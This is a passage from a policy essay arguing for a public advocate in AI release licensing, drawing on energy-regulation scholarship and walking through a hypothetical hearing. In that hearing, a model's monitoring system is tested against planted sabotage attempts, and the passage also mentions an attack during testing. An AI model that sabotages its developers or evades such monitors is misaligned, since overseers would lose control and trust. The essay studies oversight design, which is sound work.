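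*The Challenges of Participatory Administration* (Jacobs, 2024) comes closer to recommending a permanent advocate, though its subject is energy regulation. Jacobs doubts that ordinary people can take part effectively in formal, technical proceedings. Modest reforms have worked, such as letting people comment on draft rules and widening the right to intervene. More ambitious reforms, such as having agencies negotiate rules with everyone affected, have mostly failed. Jacobs attributes this to unavoidable trade-offs between public participation and other goals of regulation, such as expertise and effectiveness.

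She would rather change the law, strengthen the institutions that represent particular interests, and set up discussions with the public outside individual cases. She thinks government and independent advocates have succeeded before and can again. Her reasoning should apply to AI releases too, since they would be at least as technical as a rate case and considerably more secret. It also suggests that legislation has to come first, because an advocate can't make up for a law that gives the regulator nothing to decide.

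Jacobs also describes a cheaper step. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission revived a dormant 1978 provision for an Office of Public Participation, which helps people who lack the knowledge or money to take part and will fund intervenors in some cases. The office supports other people's arguments and doesn't need a client of its own. An AI regulator could support the existing nonprofits in the same way, but they would still need access to the evidence.

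Private proxies and a permanent advocate's office could share the work. The proxies could comment on standards, since these apply to every developer and agencies usually write them in public. The office, with secure premises and a duty of confidentiality, would be better placed to examine a single unreleased model.

### One release decision with an advocate present

Suppose Congress passed a licensing law like MONITOR and added a hearing, an advocate and a right of appeal. A company applies to release a model that can work unsupervised for several days. In its safety report, the company says its monitoring system caught 190 of 200 sabotage attempts that its own staff had planted, or 95 per cent.

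The advocate would begin by asking for documents. She could request the private version of the safety report and compare it with the public one, as METR did when it found the difference over the factor of two. She could also ask for records of any incidents during training, the results of tests the company ran but didn't report, and an earlier version of the model. She could question the engineers under oath without needing the company to confirm their answers.

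Her expert then plants 50 new attempts that the company's staff have never seen, and the system catches 30, or 60 per cent. If the model made ten independent attempts at sabotage in a year, the chance of missing at least one would be:

**1 − (share caught)¹⁰**

That comes to about 40 per cent on the company's figure and more than 99 per cent on the advocate's. The company might reply, perhaps rightly, that her attempts were unrealistic or that ten a year is far too many. But the regulator would have two figures in the record, and it would have to explain why it relied on one of them.

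The advocate could propose conditions rather than ask the regulator to ban the model. For example, the company could improve the monitoring and repeat the test with attempts designed by outsiders, or it could release the model to a few hundred customers first. The company might accept one of these to avoid a long hearing. Such a settlement could be a good result, but it would keep her expert's evidence from being argued in front of the regulator, as settlements do in rate cases.

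If the regulator approved the model unconditionally, the advocate could appeal. The court would probably check whether the regulator had dealt with her evidence, but defer to the regulator's technical judgement. Florida's courts took years to decide appeals of this kind, and customers kept paying the disputed rates in the meantime. A utility can refund an overcharge, but an AI company can't undo an attack its model has carried out or recall a model people have already downloaded. The advocate would therefore need a way to ask the court for a quick suspension of the approval, but judges would hesitate to delay a valuable product on contested evidence.

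Time would be a problem before the appeal as well. A rate case takes eight to 12 months. METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 15 weeks later. A hearing as slow as a rate case would still be going on when the company had a newer model to release. A 90-day deadline might be tolerable, but the airline advocate's experience with 30-day fare decisions suggests that a short deadline mostly helps the side that already has the evidence.

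A public advocate would leave much of the critics' work undone. If she joined only at release, she would come too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Under SAFE's approach, which includes checks before a company uses a model internally, she could step in earlier, but she would still be reacting to a case the company had filed. Others would have to invent tests for dangers not yet covered in any safety report and study models made in countries where she had no authority.

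A public advocate would also be a poor substitute for critics who warn the public. Because METR had negotiated the right to say so, it could tell the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. An advocate who read the same evidence under a confidentiality order could use it before the regulator but might not be allowed to describe it to anyone else. Congress could give her METR's right to report what a company had withheld and how much it mattered, but would have to write this into the statute, because a company would have little reason to agree later.
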